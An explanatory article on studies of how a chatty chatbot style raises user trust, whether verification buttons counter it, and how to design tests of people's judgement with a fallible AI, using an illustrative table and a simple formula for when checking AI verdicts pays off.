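People trusted the more conversational chatbot more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the chatty style making people less likely to think of the chatbot as a machine that lacks human intuition and judgement. The warning icon was not enough to counter this. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that nearly half of participants checked the answer when they had the option.

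People who chose to click may have been more sceptical already, so their lower trust is weak evidence that the optional button worked. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the researchers assigned it at random. Trattner reports that the designs with buttons reduced trust and made the chatbot's answers seem less credible.

Because every participant got a false answer, the experiment can't show whether the buttons made people better at judging the chatbot or only more distrustful of it. Participants also judged the chatbot straight away, so we don't know whether they would check the next one without a button.

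### Testing people with a fallible AI

Trattner recommends varying whether the AI is right, independently of its design and the difficulty of the claims, and reporting people's responses to good and bad advice separately. The made-up figures below illustrate why, using the percentage of headlines that people would judge correctly with three ways of using an AI.

| What people do | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Overall, AI always right | Overall, AI 80% right | Overall, AI 95% right |
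|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Ignore the AI | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Check, then decide | 92 | 50 | 92 | 84 | 90 |

If the AI is always right, people who accept every verdict score best, and checking seems like a mistake. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, people who check score higher than people who accept everything. At 95 percent, the checkers score lower again, because they reject more correct verdicts than incorrect ones.

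In general, let a be the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, h the share of wrong verdicts that a person overrules, and f the share of right verdicts that the person overrules. For claims that are either true or false, checking beats accepting everything when

(1 − a)h > af

The checkers in the table have an h of 0.50 and an f of 0.08, so checking helps them only if the AI is right less than about 86 percent of the time. If the AI were 95 percent accurate, checking would help only if they overruled at most 2.6 percent of its right verdicts. Simply teaching people to distrust AI could therefore make their judgements worse. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A person might reasonably accept a few extra mistakes about celebrity gossip to catch one wrong voting deadline. Someone who builds an AI to mislead will also choose the errors that matter most.

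A realistic error rate makes the test harder to run. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a person who judges 20 headlines will see only one wrong verdict on average. Researchers can use more headlines or make the AI err more often, but if it errs more often, participants may learn to distrust it more than they would a real product. The AI should also call some true headlines false and some false ones true, so that people can't do well by leaning towards one answer.

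Even when given after a delay, this kind of test does not measure Trattner's ETE, because people still have the AI. Researchers could measure ETE separately by allowing ordinary web search but no AI. This would show whether people can do the checking that would expose a wrong verdict. Such a test is now difficult to set up because search engines supply AI answers. In NPR's test, Google showed an AI summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and users can't opt out of these summaries. Researchers would have to provide a search tool without them, or use one such as DuckDuckGo that lets people turn them off.

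Giving the same people both tests would help show what they need. Some might do well with web search but still accept the AI's wrong verdicts, which would suggest they know how to check but don't think to do it. A prompt like Liao and Sundar's button might be enough for them. People who do badly on both tests would probably first need to learn how to check.
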